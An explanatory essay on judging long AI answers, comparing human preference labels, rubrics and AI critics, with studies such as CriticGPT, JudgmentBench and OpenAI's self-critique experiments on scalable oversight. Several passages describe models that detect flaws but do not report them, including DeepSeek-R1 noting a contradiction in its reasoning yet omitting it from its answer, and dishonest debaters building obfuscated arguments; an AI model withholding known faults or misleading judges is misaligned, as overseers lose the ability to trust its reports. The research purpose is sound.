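# AI-written critiques and human preference labels as ways of judging long answers

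## What a preference label records and what a critique records

A preference label records which of two or more answers a person judged better, but not why. A critique is a written description of specific faults in one answer, often with the faulty passages quoted. Developers of large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, need such judgments to rank models and to train them. They rely heavily on preference labels for both, which raters (the people who judge the outputs) can produce quickly. Critiques take people longer to write. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that contractors whom OpenAI paid to review short programs spent around fifty minutes on each one. Language models can now write critiques too, and a model trained or prompted to do this is called a critic.

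The difference between the two records matters most for long-form output (a report, a program, or an answer of several paragraphs or more), because many of its claims or steps can be wrong. The fault is usually obvious when a one-word answer loses a comparison, but when a twenty-page analysis loses, the fault could be in any part of it.

### From votes to scores

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best-known collector of preference labels. On its public website, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major lab uses the leaderboard and that the company's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

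Researchers now use the same procedure for much longer outputs. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where users supply a dataset and a task, two models each produce a complete analysis with code, charts and a written report, and the user picks one. The platform gathered 2,038 votes from 779 users in four months. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) assembled 6,858 votes on pairs of whole websites.

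To get from votes to a ranking, Arena and most of its imitators use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each contestant one score, r, and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose r_A is 2 and r_B is 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these percentages. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards stretch the scale to make it easier to read. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win 64% of the votes between them, as long as their answers do not differ in style.

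Giving each model a single score is a strong simplification. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the two score gaps add up to 2, which implies that A beats C 88% of the time, whether or not anyone has compared them. Real votes deviate from this. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Closely related models showed the same pattern across 1.8 million Arena votes, but correcting for it barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The scores are therefore still a reasonably good summary of which model tends to win.

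### Training on preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the same formula in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they have raters compare answers and use the results to train a reward model, typically a second language model altered to output a single number for a given question and answer. Finally, the first model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for changing it too much from its starting version. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, do without the separate reward model. These methods still learn from the same sort of label.

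In RLHF, each score applies to one answer to one question, rather than to a whole model as on a leaderboard. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the labels as closely as possible. Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B, and so predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 73%. Its error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The error is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so the surprising label changes the scores more.

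Raters often provide more than a choice between two answers, but developers discard most of the extra information before training. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic that collected preferences on an eight-point scale but kept only which answer the rater preferred. Meta used the strength of the preference in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had raters rank four to nine answers at a time, then split each ranking into pairs, which gave six pairs for four answers and thirty-six for nine. The reward model therefore learns from many pairs, each marked with the preferred answer. *From Weights to Words* (2026) calls such data "informationally sparse". A choice between two reports carries at most one bit of information, however many claims the reports contain.

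### One program, judged both ways

McAleese and colleagues give a short example in which ChatGPT had to write a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but blocks access to anything outside a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's program converts the path to its absolute form, uses Python's `startswith` to check whether it begins with "/safedir", and raises an error if it doesn't. This works on ordinary inputs.

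It also allows access to files outside `/safedir`. The program opens `/safedir_private/passwords.txt` because the path begins with the same eight characters, even though the file is in a different folder. It also follows symbolic links, which are entries inside `/safedir` that redirect to files elsewhere.

Suppose a rater compares this program with a second one and prefers the second. The developer learns only that ChatGPT's program lost, whether the rater saw the hole, liked the other program's comments, or was tired and guessed. If both programs contain the faulty test, the label still marks one as the winner, even though both are insecure. Lambert makes the general point that the chosen answer is the better of those on offer and need not be correct. A rater who overlooks the hole might also reasonably prefer ChatGPT's program, which has its own error class and tidy handling of missing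 files, to a plainer one that is safe. The reward model would then learn to score the insecure program higher.

Thousands of labels can make up for some of this. If programs with the faulty test lose more often than others, a reward model can in principle learn the pattern without anyone naming the fault, but only if enough raters notice it or happen to vote against those programs anyway. Asking raters for reasons helps a little. Sun and colleagues, who remark that a vote shows which analysis won but not why, let their users add tags such as "More accurate" or "Better code", but a developer whose program loses to one tagged "Better code" still does not know which line to fix.

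For the same program, OpenAI's critic, CriticGPT, wrote a critique that begins by quoting the line containing `startswith` and commenting that the check is insecure, because users could get around it with symbolic links or similarly named directories. It recommends `os.path.commonpath`, a Python function that compares paths folder by folder, or a sturdier method. This gives the developer the location of the fault, two ways to reproduce it and a possible fix. The developer can check each of these, for example by creating a folder called `/safedir_private`, running the program and seeing whether it opens files there. Checking also shows that `commonpath` alone is not enough. It handles similar names, but symbolic links remain a problem unless the program first resolves them to their true location.

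The critique's other comments are weaker. They criticize the program for opening files for reading only and for error messages that might expose sensitive details, and McAleese and colleagues concede that CriticGPT overstated how serious these issues were. A comment about a real but trivial fault is a nitpick, while a comment about a fault the answer does not have is a false alarm. The paper also contains at least one false alarm, in CriticGPT's comments on a pair of encryption functions. A preference label can be wrong only by naming the worse answer, but a critique can mix right and wrong comments, which whoever uses it has to sort.

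A critique of one program doesn't show whether that program is better than another. If one function is secure but crashes on missing files, and another handles missing files well but is insecure, someone still has to decide which fault is worse.

### What developers do with a critique

One option is to show the critique to a human rater, who then weighs it. In part of OpenAI's experiments, contractors reviewed programs using a form pre-filled with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, reword, delete or add to.

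A generative reward model can also turn a critique into a label with no human involved, by writing an assessment before giving its verdict. In *EnGRICH* (2026), the model receives a question and two answers, writes a critique comparing them, and ends with A or B. That verdict can be used wherever a human rater's choice would be. In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) produce a rating less directly. A judge, human or model, writes down what an answer lacks. Software then converts that text and the answer into vectors and computes the rating from how similar they are. Anyone who doubts a rating can read the text behind it.

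The model that wrote an answer can also use a critique to revise it. For the file-path program, that would mean asking ChatGPT to replace the `startswith` test. Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, works this way in its first half. A model checks its own answer against a written principle, revises it, repeats this with further principles, and then trains on the final versions. In the second half, a model takes the place of the human labeller, reading pairs of answers and picking the better one in light of a principle. However, in a human evaluation for *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), the critiques that people liked best did not always lead to the revisions they liked best.

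### Rubrics

Critiques and rubrics both break a judgment into parts, but a rubric is a list of criteria that someone fixes before grading starts. Experts wrote the rubrics for *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of AI agents on work from banking, consulting and law. These rubrics average about four short statements per task, each of which a grader can mark true or false of an agent's output. A rubric's final score is often a weighted sum. *ExecRubrics* (2026) describes the usual version, in which the grader adds up the points for the criteria that an answer meets and divides by the total of the positive points. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt about a museum exhibit of five obscure artifacts. Its hard rules require exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and its softer principles include clear and engaging language.

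A rubric for the file-path task might give 5 points for refusing paths outside `/safedir`, 3 for returning a usable file and 2 for handling missing files. A grader who sees the `startswith` test and assumes it works awards 10 out of 10. If the rubric's author had thought of similarly named folders, a criterion for them would have caught the fault in this program and in any other answer that had it. A rubric checks every answer for the same faults, but only those its author anticipated. A critic works from the answer itself and can report a fault that nobody listed in advance. But it may report different things on a second reading, and comparing the number of faults it finds in two answers is a poor way to judge which is better.

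### Three positions

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising outputs that people cannot easily judge, and it matters more as models do longer and harder work. McAleese and colleagues describe the field as training models to help people evaluate other models' output. They distinguish this from self-correction, which aims to improve the answer rather than inform the person judging it.

There are three positions on how to judge long answers. Some people would keep plain preference labels, asking raters which answer they prefer. Others would show raters an AI critic's findings and let the raters decide. The most far-reaching proposal is to let the critic do the labelling.

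Part of the disagreement is about what a rater's choice is for. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to new cases, provide evidence about some fact or about the community's views, or have some authority to decide as representatives of the public. Whether a `startswith` test is safe is a question of fact, so a rater's vote on it is evidence, and a good critic may well have better evidence. Whether an answer is too blunt is less clearly a question of fact, and if raters have authority over it, being accurate would not be enough to entitle a critic to replace them.

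Experiments can test the remaining disagreements. People disagree about whether raters reward style over substance, whether they can check the claims in a long answer, and whether they notice rare but severe flaws. They also disagree about whether critiques make raters' verdicts more accurate, or whether raters come to accept the critic's judgment even where they would have done better alone.

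## The case for asking people which answer they prefer

People are often better at comparing two things than at scoring one. A teacher who can't say whether an essay deserves 71 or 76 may still see that it is better than another. Comparisons also avoid the problem that some people mark more harshly than others, since two teachers may give an essay quite different marks but agree that it is the better of two.

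In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, showed how to turn comparisons into measurements. Thurstone started from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples on different occasions doesn't always pick the same one. The excellence that the person sees in each sample varies around a typical value. The closer two samples are in quality, the more often the choice changes, so the inconsistency itself shows how far apart they are. In the simplest version of the method, the distance between samples A and B is

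S_A − S_B = 1.41 × x

where x comes from the share of choices that favour A, converted to standard deviations on a normal curve. If A wins 76% of the time, x is 0.71 and the samples are one unit apart. If A wins 92% of the time, they are two units apart. The Bradley–Terry formula does the same job with a slightly different curve. Looking back in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called the unit "frankly subjective" but pointed out that the method allows formal checks of consistency, such as whether the distances between items add up.

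*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people compare better than they score, which Thurstone's paper had not done. The researchers used seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each task they recruited 100 people and randomly assigned them either to estimate numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. Comparing produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. People who directly compared distances between cities were wrong 17% of the time. When the researchers worked out the comparisons from other people's estimates of the distances, the error rate was 46%, and the estimates took more than three times as long. This is surprising, because two numbers contain more information than a choice between them. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare things by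 first scoring each one.

People's comparisons were least accurate on the task most like reviewing a long answer, which was judging how many misspelled words a paragraph contained. They picked the wrong paragraph 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scoring can also be better when people score fairly accurately, because a comparison gives so little information. If one item is so good that everybody picks it, more comparisons won't show how much better it is. Shah and colleagues recommend first trying both methods on a few items with known answers.

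An overall comparison also lets raters respond to qualities that nobody thought to list. An experienced lawyer may sense that a brief concedes too much, even if no rubric mentions it. Some researchers protect this first impression. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, raters heard two recordings and chose one. The software locked that choice before showing them six qualities to rate, so they could not change it to fit their ratings.

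### When a preference can be mistaken

Some defenders of preference labels go further and argue that people's preferences are themselves the standard for judging answers. Whether they are right depends on which of Coyne's three roles the rater has.

If the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgment, a label is wrong whenever the designers would have chosen differently, and the designers can freely overrule it. Coyne classifies OpenAI's InstructGPT as an example of this approach. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing raters.

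If raters provide evidence, whether a rater can be mistaken depends on the question. A rater who prefers an answer with the wrong medication dose has made a mistake, even if the preference is sincere. But when the question is what a community finds offensive, a member who finds a song lyric offensive can't be wrong in the same way. The sample could still mislead if the raters didn't resemble the community. Coyne reads early work at Anthropic as treating labels as evidence, because the company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and hoped that diverse judgments would make up for lighter checking.

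Raters' choice settles a question only when they have the authority to decide it. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a stance on a politically controversial question or decline to answer. Signing up for paid labelling work doesn't give a person that authority. Coyne argues that the raters must be a random or representative group, a sort of "mini-legislature", and that the developer must have agreed to be bound by their decision. A developer who removes raters for disagreeing with its staff has not met these conditions.

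A long answer about a medicine might contain a dose, a joke that some readers find offensive and a view on drug policy. A single preference label covers all three. Coyne therefore recommends collecting a separate judgment on each question, from raters chosen to suit it. For facts, code and most professional work, a rater's preference can be mistaken, so the case for preference labels depends on how often the labels are right.

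### Comparisons against rubrics in legal work

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, tested this with 51 practising lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience, and 30 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks included drafting counterarguments to a brief and explaining to a client what a merger agreement stopped it from doing before the deal closed.

A legal memo has no answer key, so the researchers built differences in quality into the answers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", using a prompt that set six qualities, including analytical depth and precision, to the chosen level. They generated fifty versions for each task and level. A lawyer with over thirty years of practice considered the differences realistic for the work of law-firm associates. The researchers tested whether other lawyers' judgments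 would match the intended order.

On any one task, a lawyer saw three answers, one from each level. The lawyer either scored each answer against a rubric that legal experts had written for the task, or compared the answers in pairs and had to choose a winner each time. The researchers collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

Comparisons matched the intended order far better than rubric scores did. Yang and colleagues pooled the judgments on each task and calculated their rank correlation with that order, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship and −1 is a complete reversal. The correlation averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. A comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 minutes for a rubric score. Comparisons also did better than rubric scores for all eight language models the researchers tried as graders.

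Individual lawyers were much less accurate than the pooled figure. They chose the answer of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores put pairs of answers in the intended order 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Pooling accounts for most of the difference between 66.9% and a nearly perfect ranking. On average, about 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each has a 66.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling more rubric scores doesn't help in the same way if the rubric doesn't give the better answer a higher score.

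Yang and colleagues found that answers from different levels received the same points on individual rubric criteria about three-quarters of the time. Of the 84 rubric items they examined closely, 67 matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, most often completeness. Other rubrics might have separated the levels better.

The lawyers may also have recognized qualities that the rubrics left out, but one result counts against this explanation. Lawyers with at least twenty years' experience chose the intended winner 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. If comparisons drew on expertise that is hard to put into words, the senior lawyers should have done best. But there were only seven of them, and they may have disagreed with the prompt's standard of excellence.

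The speed of the comparisons raises another doubt. In half of the pairs, one answer was at least 595 words longer than the other. At 250 words a minute, the extra words alone take more than two minutes to read. Each lawyer compared the same three answers in pairs, so they didn't have to reread everything for each comparison, but many probably still skimmed.

### Making the weaker answer longer

In 99.3% of pairs, the answer intended to be better was also longer, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Lawyers who always picked the longer answer would have been right 99.3% of the time, so they weren't following that rule, though length could still have influenced them.

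To find out, Yang and colleagues asked twelve of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent answer in each pair stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent answer by about as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one had 1,200, the new version would have about 2,800.

| Pair | Judgments | Preferred the excellent answer when it was longer | Preferred it when it was shorter |
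|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All pairs | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The lawyers now chose the supposedly weaker answer more often than not, and the excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. To estimate how much length had mattered in the first round, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer as much as being shorter now hurt it. On that assumption, length explains the whole drop, and half of it, 13.3 percentage points, is what length had added to the original win rate. Length therefore accounted for about 66% of the excellent answers' original 20.3-point advantage over chance, leaving 7.0 points. With answers of equal length, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one 57% of the time, and a majority of 17 lawyers would have been right about 72% of the time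 instead of 93%. The remaining advantage could be smaller still, as its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

Some of the 66% may not be bias. A longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and the new version of the weaker answer may have been better than the old one. The re-test also collected only comparisons, so it doesn't show whether they would still beat rubrics when length and intended quality are no longer correlated. But the figure of 0.908 clearly depends heavily on answers in which they were correlated.

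JudgmentBench compares preferences with rubrics, not with critiques, so it can't settle whether a lawyer who has read a good critique judges better than one who hasn't. It does suggest caution about turning a critic's findings into a score by adding up points, because rubrics that did this with expert-written criteria mostly failed to separate good work from better. The result is little evidence against showing a critique to a rater who then makes an overall choice. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar role for rubrics, which could inform a comparison instead of replacing it.

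### Whether there is a preference to measure

A more basic objection is that raters may not have stable preferences for a label to record. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted a psychology experiment on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared twenty pairs of short AI answers. After four of these choices, the next page presented the rejected answer as the participant's choice and asked for reasons. Participants failed to point out the switch in 91% of the 200 cases. One participant chose an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the "morning star", then praised the switched answer as specific and accurate, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

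This result doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Participants made each choice before the switch, with both answers in view. The answers were at most 500 characters long, and the page that asked for reasons showed only one of them, without an A or B label that could have revealed the switch. Some participants seem to have remembered what they chose. The reasons given fitted the original answer in 34.5% of cases and the switched one in 21%, and most of the rest were too vague to tell. The experiment is stronger evidence against trusting the reasons that raters give afterwards. For the labels themselves, the more worrying figure is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

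Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels are what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers from people who have no real opinion but reply because someone asked. In one dataset, a rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In another, a rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a nearly identical request worded differently.

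Inconsistency matters more when it shifts ratings in one direction instead of cancelling out, as happened in the harm ratings, where the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points lower for harm on average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They also simulated panels of five raters. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half reversed the full group's verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11.

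However, their measure of inconsistency is open to question. It is based on how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, relative to that person's usual variation. A careful rater who separates mild from severe prompts on the same theme could therefore look inconsistent. The data are also scores out of 100, not comparisons, so someone who gives a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next might still reliably prefer it to a rude reply. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are more concerned about judgments that involve values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or emotionally supportive.

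### What averaging can repair

Defenders of preference labels can concede that individual raters are unreliable and reply that averages are not. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) provides an example in which 80 people rated the fluency of 140 speech samples. On a scale where 1 means no random error, a single rater had a reliability of 0.371, while the average of all 80 had a reliability of 0.979. The standard formula for the reliability of k raters, when one rater has reliability r, is

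kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For these raters, it gives 0.75 for a panel of five and 0.86 for a panel of ten.

The same reasoning supports leaderboards, which can rank models correctly even if many voters are guessing. If a fifth of voters choose at random, every model's win rate moves towards 50%, but the order of the models stays the same given enough votes.

When most raters make the same mistake, adding more raters makes the wrong verdict more likely. Suppose the excellent legal answers were better than the longer ones in the re-test, but lawyers in general would choose them only 43.7% of the time. A majority of 17 lawyers would pick the better answer about 30% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 10%.

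Asking people which answer they prefer can also go wrong when some raters are much more careful than others. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) warns that treating all raters alike can distort scores and make rankings unstable, and proposes estimating each rater's reliability as well as item quality. That should reduce the influence of people who rush or guess. It may not help when most raters share a preference for long answers, since the few who don't could be rated unreliable.

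Training is harder to protect than a leaderboard, because a developer may have only one label for each pair of answers. The reward model then has to average across different pairs. Wu tested how well this works by reversing some of the labels in a training set. Randomly reversing about 16% of the labels for a small reward model, and 33% for a larger one, halved the average gap between the model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly eliminated the gap in both models. Raters are also most likely to be unsure about close pairs.

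Finally, an average can hide a division among raters. Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group's judgments only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features. If half the raters want a short report and half want a thorough one, the vote comes out even, as it would if nobody could tell the reports apart. The developer needs to know about that division on questions where Coyne would treat raters as evidence of what a community thinks.

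## The case for showing raters a critic's findings

Pooling more labels doesn't help when most raters overlook the same flaw, so some researchers would show raters a critic's findings before they judge. Their argument has four steps:

1. A rater who misses a flaw rewards it, and training then makes the flaw more common. This assumes that raters miss flaws in a consistent way rather than at random.
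2. Checking a flaw that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. A rater with little time or expertise can therefore use a critique that they couldn't have written.
3. A critic as able as the model that wrote the answer can point out the flaw. The argument can't rely on a more able critic, because the best available model has none.
4. Ratings given with the critic's help should therefore be better, provided that raters accept the good critiques and reject the bad ones.

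The main ideas come from two proposals. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. It proposes recursive reward modelling, in which a model already trained on simpler tasks helps people rate the next, more capable one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two models argue in front of a human judge, on the hypothesis that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

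Irving and colleagues use the board game Go to explain how a critic as capable as the system being judged can help a rater. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human, is good. But if a second copy of AlphaZero plays the best reply and the two play on to the end of the game, the novice only has to see who has the higher score. A legal memo has no final score, so the critic's objections to it have to end in something the rater can check.

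### Checking a reported flaw

Computer science has a precise version of the claim that checking is easier than finding. Leike and colleagues give the example of a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. Finding one can take exponentially long with known methods, but anyone can check a proposed route quickly by following it. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are much easier to check than to find.

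There is looser evidence from everyday work. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2018 paper, pointed out in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the conference accepts about a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree about 62% of the time.

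Alibaba's Qwen Team argued in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that the old intuition that checking a solution is easier than producing one is reversing for coding agents, which now write complex programs easily while people struggle to verify them. One reason is that people often don't realize what they left out of their requirements until they see a counterexample.

This is a problem for unaided raters, but not necessarily for raters with a critic. A rater can confirm the hole that CriticGPT reported in the file-path program by creating one folder and running the program, without ruling out every other possible hole, as they would have to do to confirm that the program is secure. The argument only requires that counterexamples like this one be easy to check, and a good critique supplies them.

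*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim plus a "witness", which is evidence such as a failing test or a contradiction within the answer. The critique is valid if a given verifier upholds it within a given budget. A true complaint that takes a week to confirm is therefore not valid for a rater who has ten minutes.

Some flaws cannot be demonstrated with a short piece of evidence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, which a dishonest debater can build so that an opponent can only guess where the false step is. Even an equally capable opponent who is sure the conclusion is wrong may have nothing to show the judge.

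False alarms are also harder to deal with than real faults. A rater can confirm a real bug by reproducing it, but failing to reproduce a bug doesn't prove that it isn't there. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI's automated code reviewer takes this cost into account. The value of a comment is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

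Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. Checking a comment with an 80% chance of being correct saves 48 − 5 − 2 = 41 minutes on average. If the chance is only 10%, the average is 6 − 5 − 9 = −8 minutes, a net loss. With these numbers, reading the critic's comments saves time only if more than about 21% of them are correct.

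A well-written criticism can also persuade when it is wrong. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a weak reviewing model that rejected a correct answer of 17 to a geometry problem about counting circles. The reviewer cited the nine-point circle, a real theorem about triangles, and the answering model changed its answer to 7. A human rater who half remembered the theorem might have accepted the criticism too.

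Even a true critique can mislead a rater who doesn't see the reply. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Showing raters a critic's findings is like stopping this debate after the objection, which saves time but leaves the rater to think of the reply.

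### OpenAI's first test

In the first full test of the argument, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) trained a language model both to summarize what a text said about a particular topic and to criticize such summaries. For example, one summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. Because the same model did both jobs, the critic was by design as capable as the answering model.

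Contractors read a summary alongside a text of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. They wrote down as many faults as they could find and rated the summary from 1 to 7. In half the conditions, they also saw eight critiques from the model, minus duplicates, sorted by the model's own estimate of how helpful each was. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it.

The model wrote some of the summaries, and contractors wrote others in good faith. Contractors also wrote deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw they tried to make hard to spot. They recorded each flaw, so the researchers knew what a careful rater should find. These contractors later judged whether the faults other raters reported were real.

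| Summaries | Result | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Raters found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Misleading | Share of reported faults judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Misleading | Valid faults reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Written by the model | Raters reported at least one fault | 54% | 78% |
| Written by the model | Mean rating out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

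The rise from 27% to 45% in how often raters found the intended flaw is the best evidence in the study, because someone had recorded the flaw in advance. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Still, raters with help missed the flaw more often than they found it.

The results for the model's own summaries are harder to interpret, since nobody knew how many faults these summaries had. The critic had to write a critique even when a summary was perfect, and reading eight complaints might make raters harsher. The share of reported faults that were valid barely changed when raters had help, which is somewhat reassuring. But raters with help reported more faults, so they also reported more invalid ones. The figures imply a rise from about 0.23 to 0.39 invalid faults per summary.

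Most of the extra faults were minor, and many were omissions from the summary, though raters also reported more major and critical faults. Raters took about as long with help as without it. In an earlier trial, they reported 0.74 faults per summary without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took around six minutes in each case. In the main experiment, raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. This may mean that the critiques were well written, or that raters didn't examine them closely.

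The task was also easy for people. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that raters needed at most about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, which left little room for a critic to help. The critic was trained to imitate critiques from the same pool of contractors, so it was unlikely to report a fault that none of them would have noticed. The experiment therefore shows that a critic can make up for raters' lapses of attention. It doesn't test whether raters can check a critique on a subject they don't understand, which is the situation that matters most for long professional work.

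### Telling that an answer is bad without saying why

A critic that doesn't report a flaw may have missed it, or may have detected it but been unable to explain it. Saunders and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by comparing three abilities: generating an answer, telling good answers from bad ones, and critiquing answers.

The comparison starts with two summaries a model wrote on the same topic. For generation, the researchers take the first one. For discrimination, the model estimates how likely each summary is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the one with the lower estimate. For critique, the model critiques each summary, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the fault is, and the researchers keep the better summary by those judgments. People then judge the quality of the summaries chosen by each method.

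One measure of quality is how often the chosen summary beats the first one. Choosing at random gives 50%. A perfect choice gives 75%, because the first summary is already the better one half the time, and comparing it with itself counts as half a win. If a model's discrimination reaches 62% and its critiques reach 57%, the five-point gap suggests that the model can sometimes tell that a summary is bad without writing a critique that convinces a person.

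Saunders and colleagues found such a gap for summaries, and it stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticize. Raters found no fault in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15% for the worst. But larger models were also better at discrimination, which kept the gap from narrowing.

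The researchers repeated the comparison on artificial tasks, where a program could check every answer and critique. Discrimination did better than critique on logic puzzles but worse on adding six-digit numbers and on reading comprehension. The gap seemed to shrink with model size on most of these tasks but to grow on reading comprehension.

Critiques can outperform a discriminator because a person checks them. If the model guesses at a fault and is wrong, that person rejects the critique, whereas nobody corrects the discriminator's estimates. For summaries, critiques did worse than the discriminator despite this advantage. Giving the person eight critiques instead of one narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

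However, the discriminator may sometimes have been right without detecting a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it could recognize a contractor's writing style and guess that their summaries tend to be poor. Part of the gap would then come from useful guesses rather than from flaws the model had found but not reported. Leike called the gap "surprisingly small" and wrote that the team had since struggled to produce a clean example of it, including on code. He still found it worrying that the gap didn't shrink with model size.

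The result weakens the premise that an equally able critic can point out the flaw. The critic also has to explain the flaw in a way a rater can check, and in this study greater capability didn't reliably close the gap between the flaws models could detect and those they could explain. The argument can still hold if critics point out many flaws but not all. But if developers train a model on critic-assisted ratings, it may learn to avoid only the faults the critic can explain.

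Later studies give mixed results on how well models find their own faults. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 pieces of AI-written code that a theorem prover had shown to be vulnerable and asked each model to review its own code for security problems. The models identified 70 of the 89 as vulnerable. This supports the premise well, although the study told the models what sort of fault to look for, and it couldn't measure false alarms because the test included no safe code.

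*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they appeared to come from someone else. The average shortfall, or "blind spot", was 64.5%. A developer can partly avoid this by giving the answer to a separate critic instead of asking the model to correct itself as it writes.

A model may write down a flaw while reasoning and still not tell the user about it. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes a problem with contradictory information about how much yarn someone had used. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 noted the contradiction in its working but didn't mention it in its final answer. Since the model was able to state the flaw, asking it directly for faults might have been enough to get it to report this one.

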